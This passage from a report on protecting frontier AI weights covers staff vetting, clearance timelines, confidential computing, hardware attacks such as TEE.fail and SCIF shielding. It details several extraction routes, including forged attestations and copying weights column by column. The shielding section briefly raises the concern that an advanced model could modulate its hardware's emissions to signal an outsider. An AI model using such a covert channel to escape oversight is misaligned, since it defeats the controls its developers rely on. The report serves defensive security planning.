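According to that guidance, some insider crimes follow long periods of resentment and conflict with colleagues. Far more people are resentful at work than steal anything, so these signs can justify a closer look but not a punishment. If staff come to believe that the program treats complaints as evidence of disloyalty, they may stop reporting problems, including security problems. A developer whose researchers openly argue with management about safety should state in writing that lawful criticism does not count as a warning sign.

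### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access each job gives to protected models and critical security systems. They call the scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances. The company assigns a level to every position and reviews that level each year.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
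|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel, acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

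Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances. The company checks the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. People can start work with provisional access before their vetting is complete if the company adds other safeguards.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas, called Red Zones, without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting technicians and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log everything they do. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes more than eight full-time custodians.

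The escort rule could be far more demanding than it looks, because the draft SL5 standard also puts every terminal on the SL5 network inside a Red Zone, including those in ordinary research offices. Taken literally, these rules would bar researchers at SenL-3 or SenL-4 from using those terminals without an escort. A developer would have to vet most of its researchers to the custodians' level, assign many escorts, or persuade the task force to adopt a gentler rule for offices that hold no weights. It should settle this before estimating its vetting costs, because the outcome could raise the number of SenL-5 staff from a few dozen to several hundred.

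### The US clearance pipeline

A government clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information. As ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions* explains, both people and companies can hold one. For a private company and its staff, the process has six steps:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company because a contract requires access to classified information. Neither a company nor an employee can apply without a sponsor.
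2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether to give the company a facility clearance. It examines the company's ownership and any foreign influence over it, and the most senior managers need clearances of their own.
3. The employee fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. The government sent back 2.9 per cent of cases between April and June 2026, at an average cost of 12.5 days each, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).
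4. Investigators examine the person's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use. As Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* describes, they may also interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives.
5. In a step called adjudication, officials weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance.
6. Continuous vetting begins. Automated checks search official records for new problems, such as an arrest, and alert security staff. This has largely replaced the old system of a new investigation every five years.

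The first step is the most awkward for an AI developer. A private company's weights are not normally classified, so guarding them is not enough to qualify anyone for a security clearance. The developer needs a government contract that involves classified work, and it can then nominate only employees who need classified information for that work. A developer that already has such a contract could get part of its security team cleared, but probably not everyone on its access list.

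Access to sensitive compartmented information, the most tightly held intelligence, also requires a separate nomination. An industry member complained at a March 2026 meeting that problems with these nominations had gone unresolved for more than a year, according to NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises on clearances for contractors.

### How long a team of 50 would wait

The most relevant figures are DCSA's averages for company staff, which the trade publication ClearanceJobs reported after a committee meeting in summer 2026. The government-wide figures are lower.

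| Measure, in days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff, average of all cases | 197 | 243 |
| Application stage | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Whole government, fastest 90 per cent, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |

The last two rows cover moderate-risk jobs, which include Secret, and high-risk jobs, which include Top Secret. The government-wide totals also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which is one reason they are so much lower. A developer should plan with the averages for company staff.

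Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first gave 104 days as the official processing time for Secret clearances in one quarter, then three months later gave 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change.

An average does not tell a manager when the whole team will be ready, because a few people will have much slower cases. High-risk investigations between April and June 2026 averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent and 82 days overall. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1, or 217 days. If investigations of company staff vary in the same proportion, and the other two stages take their average time, a team of 50 that applies on the same day can expect roughly these waits:

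| Team of 50 | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| First 45 people, on average | 189 days | 225 days |
| Last five people, on average | 272 days | 403 days |

A team that applied for Top Secret clearances in early October 2026 would have most of them around May 2027 and the last few around November. The slowest cases will probably be people with the most foreign relatives and travel, who are common in AI research. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that many applicants wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret, because of complex cases and polygraph backlogs.

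This estimate assumes that the company already has a sponsor and a facility clearance. If it first had to get its senior managers cleared, and that took the average 243 days, the last of the 50 would get their clearances around July 2028, after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to win the contract.

Interim clearances can greatly shorten the wait by giving someone temporary access after the first checks, while the full investigation continues. Across the government, about 80 per cent of workers start on some kind of preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). If that share held for the team of 50, about 40 people could start within a month or so. This estimate is optimistic, because the 80 per cent figure comes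 from only about half of agencies and includes jobs that require no access to secrets.

Interim access saves time by postponing the more thorough checks. The preliminary decision relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few databases that tend to yield useful information, and a well-prepared agent may pass all of those. Temporary access can also outlast its purpose. Homeland Security Newswire cites a press report that a White House aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal process. A developer that uses interim access should set it to expire automatically on a fixed date.

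Waiting times may improve, but relying on that would be risky. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that initial Top Secret cases took steadily longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The government-wide figure then fell from 205 days to 148 in one quarter. Meanwhile, DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 between April and June, partly because continuous vetting produced more alerts that needed follow-up. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the agency was trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass them to a person. For company staff, adjudication takes longer than investigation, so faster record checks alone would leave more than half of the wait unchanged.

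### Foreign staff, the law and people who refuse

According to the official *Frequently Asked Questions about the Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Process*, DCSA's predecessor in this work gave clearances to "U.S. citizen employees of a contractor", and citizenship is still the normal requirement. That excludes a large part of the field. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. These figures measure education, not citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans, but a citizens-only rule would still bar many of a typical laboratory's best people from the most sensitive work.

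A company generally cannot adopt such a rule on its own, because US law forbids employers to favor citizens over permanent residents and refugees in hiring unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Treating existing staff differently because of their national origin can also be illegal. The company can ask everyone in the same job the same questions about foreign ties and judge each answer on its facts. Thiergart and colleagues leave open what screening would be equivalent for foreign citizens and for staff in offices abroad.

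Other laws limit what the company may find out about its staff. Federal law requires a company to get written consent before it buys a background report, and bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether intensive monitoring is feasible under California's laws on privacy and background investigations or Illinois's law on biometric data. California also voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so the restrictions on custodians who leave would have to be about secrecy and returning property, at least for staff in San Francisco.

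Some researchers will refuse to tell their employer about their debts and foreign friends. Refusing is poor evidence of disloyalty, since they may have private reasons or relatives in a country where exposure is dangerous. The simplest response is to offer them work that doesn't need direct access to the weights. This works only if the narrow interfaces are already good enough for serious research, which is another reason to build them before strict vetting starts.

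If a vetting rule drives ten experienced researchers to a less secure rival, the lab may protect its weight file but still lose control of the methods that produced it, because the researchers take that knowledge with them.

### What vetting has missed

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee shows how little a check at hiring can achieve. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal account over about a year. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid Google's detection tools. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

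By the prosecutors' account, a Chinese company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer in June 2022, and he later founded a company in China, without telling Google about either. He spent several months in China while the copying was under way. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it seem that he was there. Google found the full extent of the uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. A background check in 2019 could not have found a job offer made in 2022, but comparing his downloads with travel reports and declarations of outside work would have had a much better chance of exposing what he was doing.

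Government vetting fails too. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance when he began posting classified documents in an online chat group in 2022. His superiors warned him twice that autumn about his handling of intelligence, and a colleague saw him viewing material unrelated to his job again early in 2023. He kept his access until his arrest that April, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had known about his behaviour and failed to report it fully.

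Both men worked with files small enough to copy in ordinary ways, so their cases don't show how easily an insider could remove terabytes of weights. The cases do suggest that a developer will benefit more from acting quickly on warning signs than from making its entry checks more elaborate.

### Whether vetting is worth what it costs

Supporters of strict vetting argue that a state can defeat a two-person rule by recruiting two people. On the earlier illustrative figures, that risk is about 0.04 per cent a year for a group of 30. Vetting that halved each person's chance of being recruited would cut it to about 0.01 per cent, because the probability for a pair depends on the square of the individual probability. Strict vetting also makes recruitment harder, because the attacker has to find someone able to withstand continued scrutiny.

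Critics can argue that because disloyalty is probably rare, vetting would mostly reject loyal people. Suppose a company vets 1,000 people, one of whom is disloyal, and its process catches nine in ten disloyal people but wrongly rejects one in 20 loyal ones. It would reject about 50 loyal employees and still have a one in ten chance of missing the disloyal one. The rejections would probably fall most heavily on people with foreign families. Other people may resign in protest or never apply, and the total damage to the company's research could be greater than the loss from a theft.

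Much of this disagreement depends on how many people the company vets. At the same error rate, vetting 30 custodians would wrongly reject one or two, who can move to other work. The case for strict vetting seems stronger for a group that small, but the critics are probably right about vetting a whole research staff. Researchers who never touch the weights but know the methods are a hard case between the two, because restricting access can't remove what they already know.

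Nobody has shown that private vetting can work against a state, even for only the 30 staff who keep access. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and ask for evidence from organisations that have tried private or government vetting. They require two people to approve operations on the weights partly because they do not trust private checks to catch a sophisticated agent.

Nevo proposes a middle course, in which DCSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He says the process may need exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, and the commission requires them to vet anyone who enters the protected areas unescorted. The checks cover identity, work and credit history, character and psychological fitness, and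 a federal law lets operators obtain criminal records from the FBI. Supervisors and colleagues must then watch for worrying changes in behaviour and report them.

This would give AI companies better records and a firmer legal basis without making their weights classified or requiring every custodian to be a citizen. It would also require new rules and perhaps an act of Congress, so no developer can predict when it would happen. The comparison with reactor operators is imperfect in a way that matters to the critics, because AI researchers who dislike the scrutiny can leave for a start-up that pays more and doesn't screen its staff, while reactor operators cannot. If the screening applied to every frontier developer, researchers would have less reason to leave one American laboratory for another, although they could still go abroad.

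Nevo's smaller proposal, to speed up security clearances for key people in the industry, would help sooner. A few cleared security staff could then receive classified warnings about attempts to recruit their colleagues, which no commercial background check can provide.

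## Confidential computing and hardware roots of trust

Vetting makes it less likely that a server's administrator is disloyal, but anyone who controls the operating system can normally read everything in the server's memory. Encrypting the weights on disk does not prevent this, because the server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

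Confidential computing keeps the readable copy of the weights inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The server's administrators, a cloud provider's staff and an intruder using their logins see only encrypted data. In 2024 RAND recommended confidential computing as an urgent measure, but judged that the version for AI chips was close to ready for production, not yet there. A basic version is now commercially available. The version in the draft SL5 standard needs features that commercial chips still lacked when Thiergart and colleagues reviewed them in March 2026.

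### From encrypted file to running model

The process depends on a hardware root of trust, a component built into a chip that holds its identity keys and checks the code it starts. The manufacturer certifies these keys, so that others can verify the chip's signatures. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a model starts up in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage. It keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
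2. When the machine that will run the model starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
3. The program in the protected area creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprints and the public key. This signed report is the attestation.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it back.
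5. Only the program in the protected area has the matching private key, so only that program can read the reply. It fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads the model.
6. Users' prompts arrive encrypted, and the model's answers leave encrypted.

The last step protects customers' data rather than the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting each as an independent goal, so a developer that has a short deadline and worries mainly about weight theft can complete the first five steps and postpone the sixth.

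An intruder who controls everything outside the protected area can still switch off the machine or delete the file. To read the weights, they must find a flaw in the protected program or the hardware, get a malicious program onto the approved list, or cause the key server to wrongly release the key to a machine without protection.

### The key server and the approved program

The key deserves as much care as the weights because it is small enough to slip through any cap on outgoing data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it:

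| Where the key server runs | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Often able to check attestations already | Anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, or the provider itself, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the developer owns | The provider cannot change the rules | The developer has to write the attestation checks itself and secure a connection over an outside network |
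| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves the protected hardware | It is hard to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. A developer could start with the first and move the key later, but until then it would mostly have to trust the cloud provider not to access the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the model. That would be awkward for a public service that restarts machines often, but practical for a dangerous internal model that staff load twice a week.

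The protected program must be able to decrypt the weights, so a flaw in it can expose them. In the reference design, the program only loads and runs models, and it contains no secrets and as little outside code as possible. The same program can load many models, so the developer seldom has to change it. Reviewers can then check all of its source code.

Reproducible builds let people check that a finished program matches its source code. Two teams compile the same code on separate machines and should get exactly the same file. If an intruder has tampered with one of the machines, the files will differ. This comparison would probably have exposed the SolarWinds back door, which attackers inserted while the company was building its software.

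Control of the approved list is now as sensitive as access to the weights, so changes to it need a second approver and a delay, like other changes to the weight interface. Someone also has to remove old versions from the list. Otherwise, an attacker who finds a flaw in a retired program can start that program again, pass attestation and use the flaw to reach the decrypted weights.

The design covers only inference (running a finished model) and does not address the links between accelerators. Training outside a protected area leaves unencrypted weights on the training cluster. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready.

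### What each generation of chips protects

Each generation of NVIDIA's chips can put more accelerators inside one protected area. The speed figures below for Hopper and Blackwell come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). Both teams work for confidential computing companies, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small or that engineers can reduce it.

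| Chips | What one protected area can cover | Speed lost when running models | Availability in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200), protected mode since 2023 | One accelerator, or a whole connected group assigned to one customer | About 11% on one H200 | On sale and for rent |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300), announced in 2024 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 accelerators with encrypted links | 1–3% if well configured, 13–39% with much standard software | On sale and for rent, but only with a suitable host processor |
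| NVIDIA Vera Rubin, announced in January 2026 | A rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors | 2% at best, by NVIDIA's own claim | First deliveries |

Hopper introduced the protected mode for single accelerators. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk dates this to 2023 and Google's first protected cloud clusters with H100s to May 2025. When a model needs several Hopper chips, one customer has to take the whole connected group, and the protection depends on nobody else having access to the links between the chips.

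Blackwell encrypts those links, which makes it much more useful for large models. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, which is too large for the roughly 1.5 TB of usable accelerator memory in an eight-chip B200 server. At eight bits per weight, it takes up 1 TB and would fit in one server with encrypted links throughout.

Blackwell's protected mode also needs a host processor with its own protected area, such as recent Intel and AMD server chips. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace, the processor it pairs with Blackwell in its large rack systems, and as supported on Grace's successor, Vera. A developer that uses Grace Blackwell racks therefore cannot get the full protection through a software update.

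VentureBeat describes Vera Rubin as the first platform with confidential computing across a whole rack's processors, accelerators and links. At 288 GB per accelerator, the rack holds about 20 TB, enough for several copies of the example model. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production, and HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) that deliveries had begun that month. Outside researchers have had little time to test the platform's speed or security.

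Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, so they can plan the security features themselves. In November 2025 Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, inside protected areas meant to keep users' data from Google's staff. Amazon's cloud servers use its Nitro system, separate chips and software designed so that Amazon's staff cannot log in to customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon includes this guarantee in its service terms and that an outside security firm has reviewed it. In 2024 Amazon said it planned an encrypted path into Trainium2, its AI chip, which went on general sale that December. Buyers would need to check whether the machines on offer include that path. The benchmarks by Asad, Grunseid, Yin and Wang cover only NVIDIA's chips, so a developer that uses TPUs or Trainium would need its own measurements.

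### Open roots of trust

Most roots of trust are secret designs that customers have to take on faith. Two projects publish theirs so that anyone can inspect them.

Google and its partners announced OpenTitan, a separate security chip, in November 2019. The first commercial chips were ready in early 2024, and production began in February 2025, more than five years after the announcement. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a block that chip makers build into their own processors and accelerators, in October 2022. Customers cannot buy it as a separate chip. The project finished its first full version in 2024, and each manufacturer then had to fit it into a new product.

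An open design could shorten part of the work for SL4, because RAND asks for a source-code audit of devices' hardware and a vendor may refuse to show a secret design. It would not prove that the factory made the chip exactly as published. A root of trust establishes what the chip is and what code it started, but the rest of the chip still has to keep other programs away from the weights.

### The cost in speed

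Protected mode barely slows the accelerator's own arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. Most of the slowdown occurs when data and commands cross between the host processor and the accelerator, because both must pass everything through an encrypted staging area. The transfer rate to a single B300 fell from 55 gigabytes per second to 11.

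Small, frequent crossings do the most damage. Asad and Grunseid found that each command the processor sends takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. The delay for each step of text generation is therefore roughly:

*extra time* = *number of commands* × 12 µs

In one test, the widely used program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Engineers can reduce this delay by recording a whole step in advance and replaying it with a single command. In a small test program, this cut the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

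The published figures differ so widely mainly because the teams used different software settings. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid lost 34 to 39 per cent with an unmodified version of SGLang, another common program for running models. After they applied patches for protected mode, the loss usually fell below 1 per cent on a single accelerator and was 1.5 to 3 per cent for a large model on four or eight.

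Yin and Wang measured losses of about 13 to 27 per cent on several models with standard software. For one model, output fell from 4,522 tokens per second to 3,550 in protected mode. Switching off a feature meant to overlap several transfers raised it to 4,104, recovering 57 per cent of the loss. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, so small differences between their figures mean little. But the two papers agree on where the time is lost.

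A developer that runs 10,000 accelerators would need about 310 more to make up for a 3 per cent loss in performance, but about 5,400 more to make up for a 35 per cent loss. A trial with untuned software could therefore lead managers to reject the measure because of a loss that a few months of engineering would remove.

Confidential computing slows training more than it slows running a model. Asad and Grunseid lost 10 to 13 per cent of training speed on eight accelerators, all because the traffic between them was encrypted. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take 100 to 103 days. A frontier training run uses thousands of accelerators in many servers, and neither paper measured protected traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder. Confidential computing is therefore much better established for running models than for training them.

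NVIDIA also restricts precise timing and disables detailed performance tracing in protected mode, because the measurements could leak protected data. This matters little for a stable public service, but it would hinder engineers trying to speed up new training code.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of the host processors that NVIDIA's chips rely on.

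| Attack and date | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in how AMD checked processor updates, February 2025 | Administrator control of the machine | None | AMD issued a fix |
| Battering RAM and WireTap, autumn 2025 | Physical access to a server with the older DDR4 memory | About $50 and under $1,000 | Outside the scope of the protection |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to a server with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Outside the scope of the protection |
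| StackWarp, January 2026 | Administrator control of the machine | None | AMD issued a fix |

TEE.fail matters most for weights because it also undermines the protection on the accelerator. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but an observer can match encrypted values to common data and compile a dictionary of the matches (Intel, 2025). The researchers recovered secret keys this way, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025).

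Someone with such a signing key can forge the report in step 3. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker could then run AI work on NVIDIA accelerators without protection while claiming that the protection is on. If the key server accepts the forged report, it will send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine whose memory the attacker can read.

Intel and AMD do not plan to stop physical attacks of this type. Intel repeated that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Their position is defensible for a product sold mainly to keep out other customers and a cloud provider's remote administrators. It does not suit weights that a state wants to steal, since RAND's SL4 and SL5 require protection against physical attacks. The equipment costs no more than RAND's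 budget for an amateur attacker, although using it takes far more skill and requires physical access to the inside of the server.

If the key server accepts any genuine processor of the right model, an attacker could buy one, extract its signing key in a private laboratory and use the key to forge attestation reports. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server. A developer can make this much harder by accepting reports only from machines on its own list, and by removing a machine from the list when it leaves the building. This software change takes weeks. The attacker then has to tamper with a listed machine, so guards and locked racks have to stop the physical attacks that the chip does not resist.

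Attacks that need only administrator control are more dangerous to a developer that installs updates slowly, because a remote intruder can use them. Vendors at least treat the weaknesses behind these attacks as faults and fix them. The key server can refuse machines that lack the latest fix, because attestation shows which version of its built-in software the processor is running. Refusing them may take part of a public service offline, so the company should decide in advance how many days its machines have to install an update.

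### What the SL5 draft still finds missing

The draft standard requires an accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker fully controls the host machine. Blackwell does not meet this requirement because its memory isolation and checks on code depend on the host processor's protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the two chips as two protected areas joined by an encrypted channel, with the processor decrypting the weights and then encrypting them again for the accelerator. Anyone who breaks the processor's protection, as the TEE.fail researchers did, can read the weights there.

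In the alternative design, the weights stay encrypted as they pass through the host, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that works this way. Vera Rubin, by contrast, extends the protected area to include NVIDIA's own processors. That removes the reliance on Intel and AMD, but the accelerator still appears to depend on its host.

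The draft also requires tamper protection wherever readable data exists, including in the accelerator's computing cores and memory. For example, the chip could erase its secrets when it detects that someone has opened it. The two benchmark papers disagree about whether accelerator memory is currently encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, while Yin and Wang, citing a detailed study of NVIDIA's architecture, write that the chip blocks access to the memory but does not encrypt its contents. If Yin and Wang are right, anyone who physically tapped the accelerator's memory could read the weights. Tapping it would be harder than tapping a server's main memory, because the accelerator's memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip.

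A less obvious gap is that permitted operations can leak data when combined. To produce any answer, the accelerator has to multiply tables of weights by lists of numbers and let results leave the chip, so both operations must be allowed. If a compromised host sends a list of zeros with a single 1, the multiplication returns one column of the table unchanged. By moving the 1 along and exporting each result, the host could copy a table with 10,000 columns in 10,000 steps, each of which looks like normal work. Checking the signature on each operation doesn't prevent this, because every operation is genuine. Two possible defenses are to check the order of operations or to run only blocks of code verified as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either is feasible for training and interpretability research, where the order changes often.

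Yin and Wang describe another gap, which affects groups of Blackwell accelerators. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets the routes for traffic between the accelerators. The attestation does not yet cover this program or the routes, so a customer who rents part of a server has to trust whoever runs the host. This matters less to a developer that owns its servers, though an intruder who controls the host could still change the routes.

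### Why the strong form takes years

Nobody can add memory isolation or tamper protection to a finished chip. NVIDIA announced Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in January 2026. The draft standard appeared two months later, far too late to influence Vera Rubin's design. NVIDIA's public roadmap schedules Feynman, its next new architecture, for 2028. NVIDIA has probably already settled Feynman's main security features because the chip is due in two years, so a requirement that a developer raises now might not appear in a product until around 2030, two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

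Enough of the new chips then have to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues want each developer to test a sample before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned software. If testing reveals a serious flaw, the developer could have to wait for a corrected chip.

Replacing the installed machines takes longer. Suppose a developer doubles its computing capacity every year and buys only protected machines from now on. After one year, half of its capacity would be protected, and after two years, three quarters. It could keep its most sensitive models on the protected machines from the first day, but those models could not use the rest of the fleet. A company that wants to train its next model on all its machines would lose far more by giving up half of its capacity for a year than by running 3 per cent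 slower.

More money helps with only some of this. A large customer can pay for earlier deliveries or retire old machines sooner. It can also design its own accelerator, as Google and Amazon have done, but a company starting from nothing would probably need several years and would risk a slow or faulty first chip.

### What a developer can switch on within months

A developer that already owns Hopper or Blackwell servers with suitable processors can start without buying anything. One that rents servers can look for a provider that offers the protected mode. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius among the providers adopting it. The times below are estimates based on the kinds of work involved, and several steps can overlap.

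| Step | Estimated time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| List the machines that support protected mode | 2–4 weeks | Shows how much of the fleet can take part |
| Run a trial on one server and tune the software | 1–3 months | Gives a realistic figure for the loss of speed |
| Release keys only to attested machines on the developer's own list | 2–4 months | Makes a stolen encrypted file useless without the key |
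| Write and audit a small program that loads the model, with a reproducible build | 3–6 months | Leaves less code that could leak the weights |
| Move one internal model to protected machines | 4–8 months | Shuts out the machines' administrators |
| Move the public service | 9–18 months | Does the same for the most numerous copies |
| Train a frontier model entirely in protected areas | 2 years or more | Protects the weights from the beginning |

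An internal model is the better place to start. It has fewer users and needs fewer machines, so the developer can accept an occasional outage while engineers learn how the system fails.

The public service takes longer because its operators have to change how they start machines, install updates and investigate faults. Loading the model can also be slow. In Yin and Wang's tests, copying a model with 120 billion parameters into a protected accelerator took 287 seconds with the standard software, but 8 seconds with a program they wrote for the purpose. A service that needs five minutes to restart each machine recovers slowly from an outage, and its staff will be tempted to turn off the protection in an emergency. The key server should therefore never release a key to an unprotected machine, and the developer should keep enough protected machines in reserve to restore the service.

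A developer that concentrates on this work could have a basic form of confidential computing in place for its most sensitive models after about a year. A remote intruder with an administrator's login would then need to exploit another flaw to get the weights from those machines. A technician with a memory probe might still be able to extract them. These protections would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

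## Building and accrediting a secure facility

Today's protected chips do not stop a person who can open the server and attach a probe, so the building has to keep that person out. It also has to contain the signals computers give off. US intelligence agencies have public construction rules for rooms that do both, and Thiergart and colleagues base the physical requirements of their draft SL5 standard on them. Builders can meet many of the rules with ordinary materials. The long lead times come from adapting the rules to a hall full of accelerators, getting approval for the design and the finished room, and buying parts that nobody has tampered with.

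### What the construction rules require

The rules for SCIFs come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) turns them into detailed specifications for builders. The walls, floor, ceiling, doors and every opening for a pipe or duct form one continuous enclosure. The suggested standard wall has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-absorbing filling and sealant along the top and bottom. It runs from the true floor to the true ceiling so that nobody can get over it above the ceiling tiles or under it through a raised floor.

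The rules are stricter for open storage, where secret material stays outside safes when the room is empty. A data hall holding weights would probably count as open storage, because a running cluster can't be kept in a safe. Builders then have to add steel mesh or plywood to the walls, unless the site has an outer layer of protection such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. The same document's rules for SCIFs abroad recommend these stronger walls where a room has to resist forced entry for five minutes.

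Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm in open storage, or 15 if the storage has an outer layer of protection. Thiergart and colleagues summarise the rule more strictly, allowing five minutes for all open storage and 15 only for material locked in approved containers. The difference affects where a developer on a large, remote site has to station its guards.

Neither response time is short enough if an intruder is already inside and the stored weights are unencrypted. A portable drive that writes two gigabytes per second could copy the 2 TB file from the earlier example in 17 minutes and the 500 GB version in just over four minutes.

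The draft is also stricter than the official rules on entrances. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises a vestibule where practical, while the draft requires two interlocking doors at every entrance and exit, with sensors that detect a second person following the first through. Two authorised people must always be present inside the facility.

### Why the room needs shielding

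Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and draws varying amounts of power, and both can depend on the data it is processing. According to IAPS, attackers can measure these signals to infer secrets, including encryption keys. A key is a much more practical target than the weights because it is so much smaller. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, and that independent researchers struggle to study the hardware because its designs are secret.

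For a SCIF, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs protection against leaking signals. The draft SL5 standard always requires that protection. Metal shielding in the perimeter blocks radio signals, and dedicated equipment conditions the power supply so that nobody can study the cluster's activity from the power lines. All equipment must be wired, since a wireless device would transmit from inside the shield. Cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the protected area run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted.

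Racks that hold weights need a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, letting through one ten-billionth of their power. An additional reason for the shield, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced model might be able to vary the machine's emissions on purpose to communicate with someone outside.

A developer may not need every part of ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues base the choice on whether the developer is worried only about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, does little to protect weights, because conversations don't reveal them, but it matters in a room where researchers discuss how they trained the model.

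### What a developer can add to a working data hall

The times below are estimates for a hall already in use, based on the kinds of work involved.

| Part | What adding it involves | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
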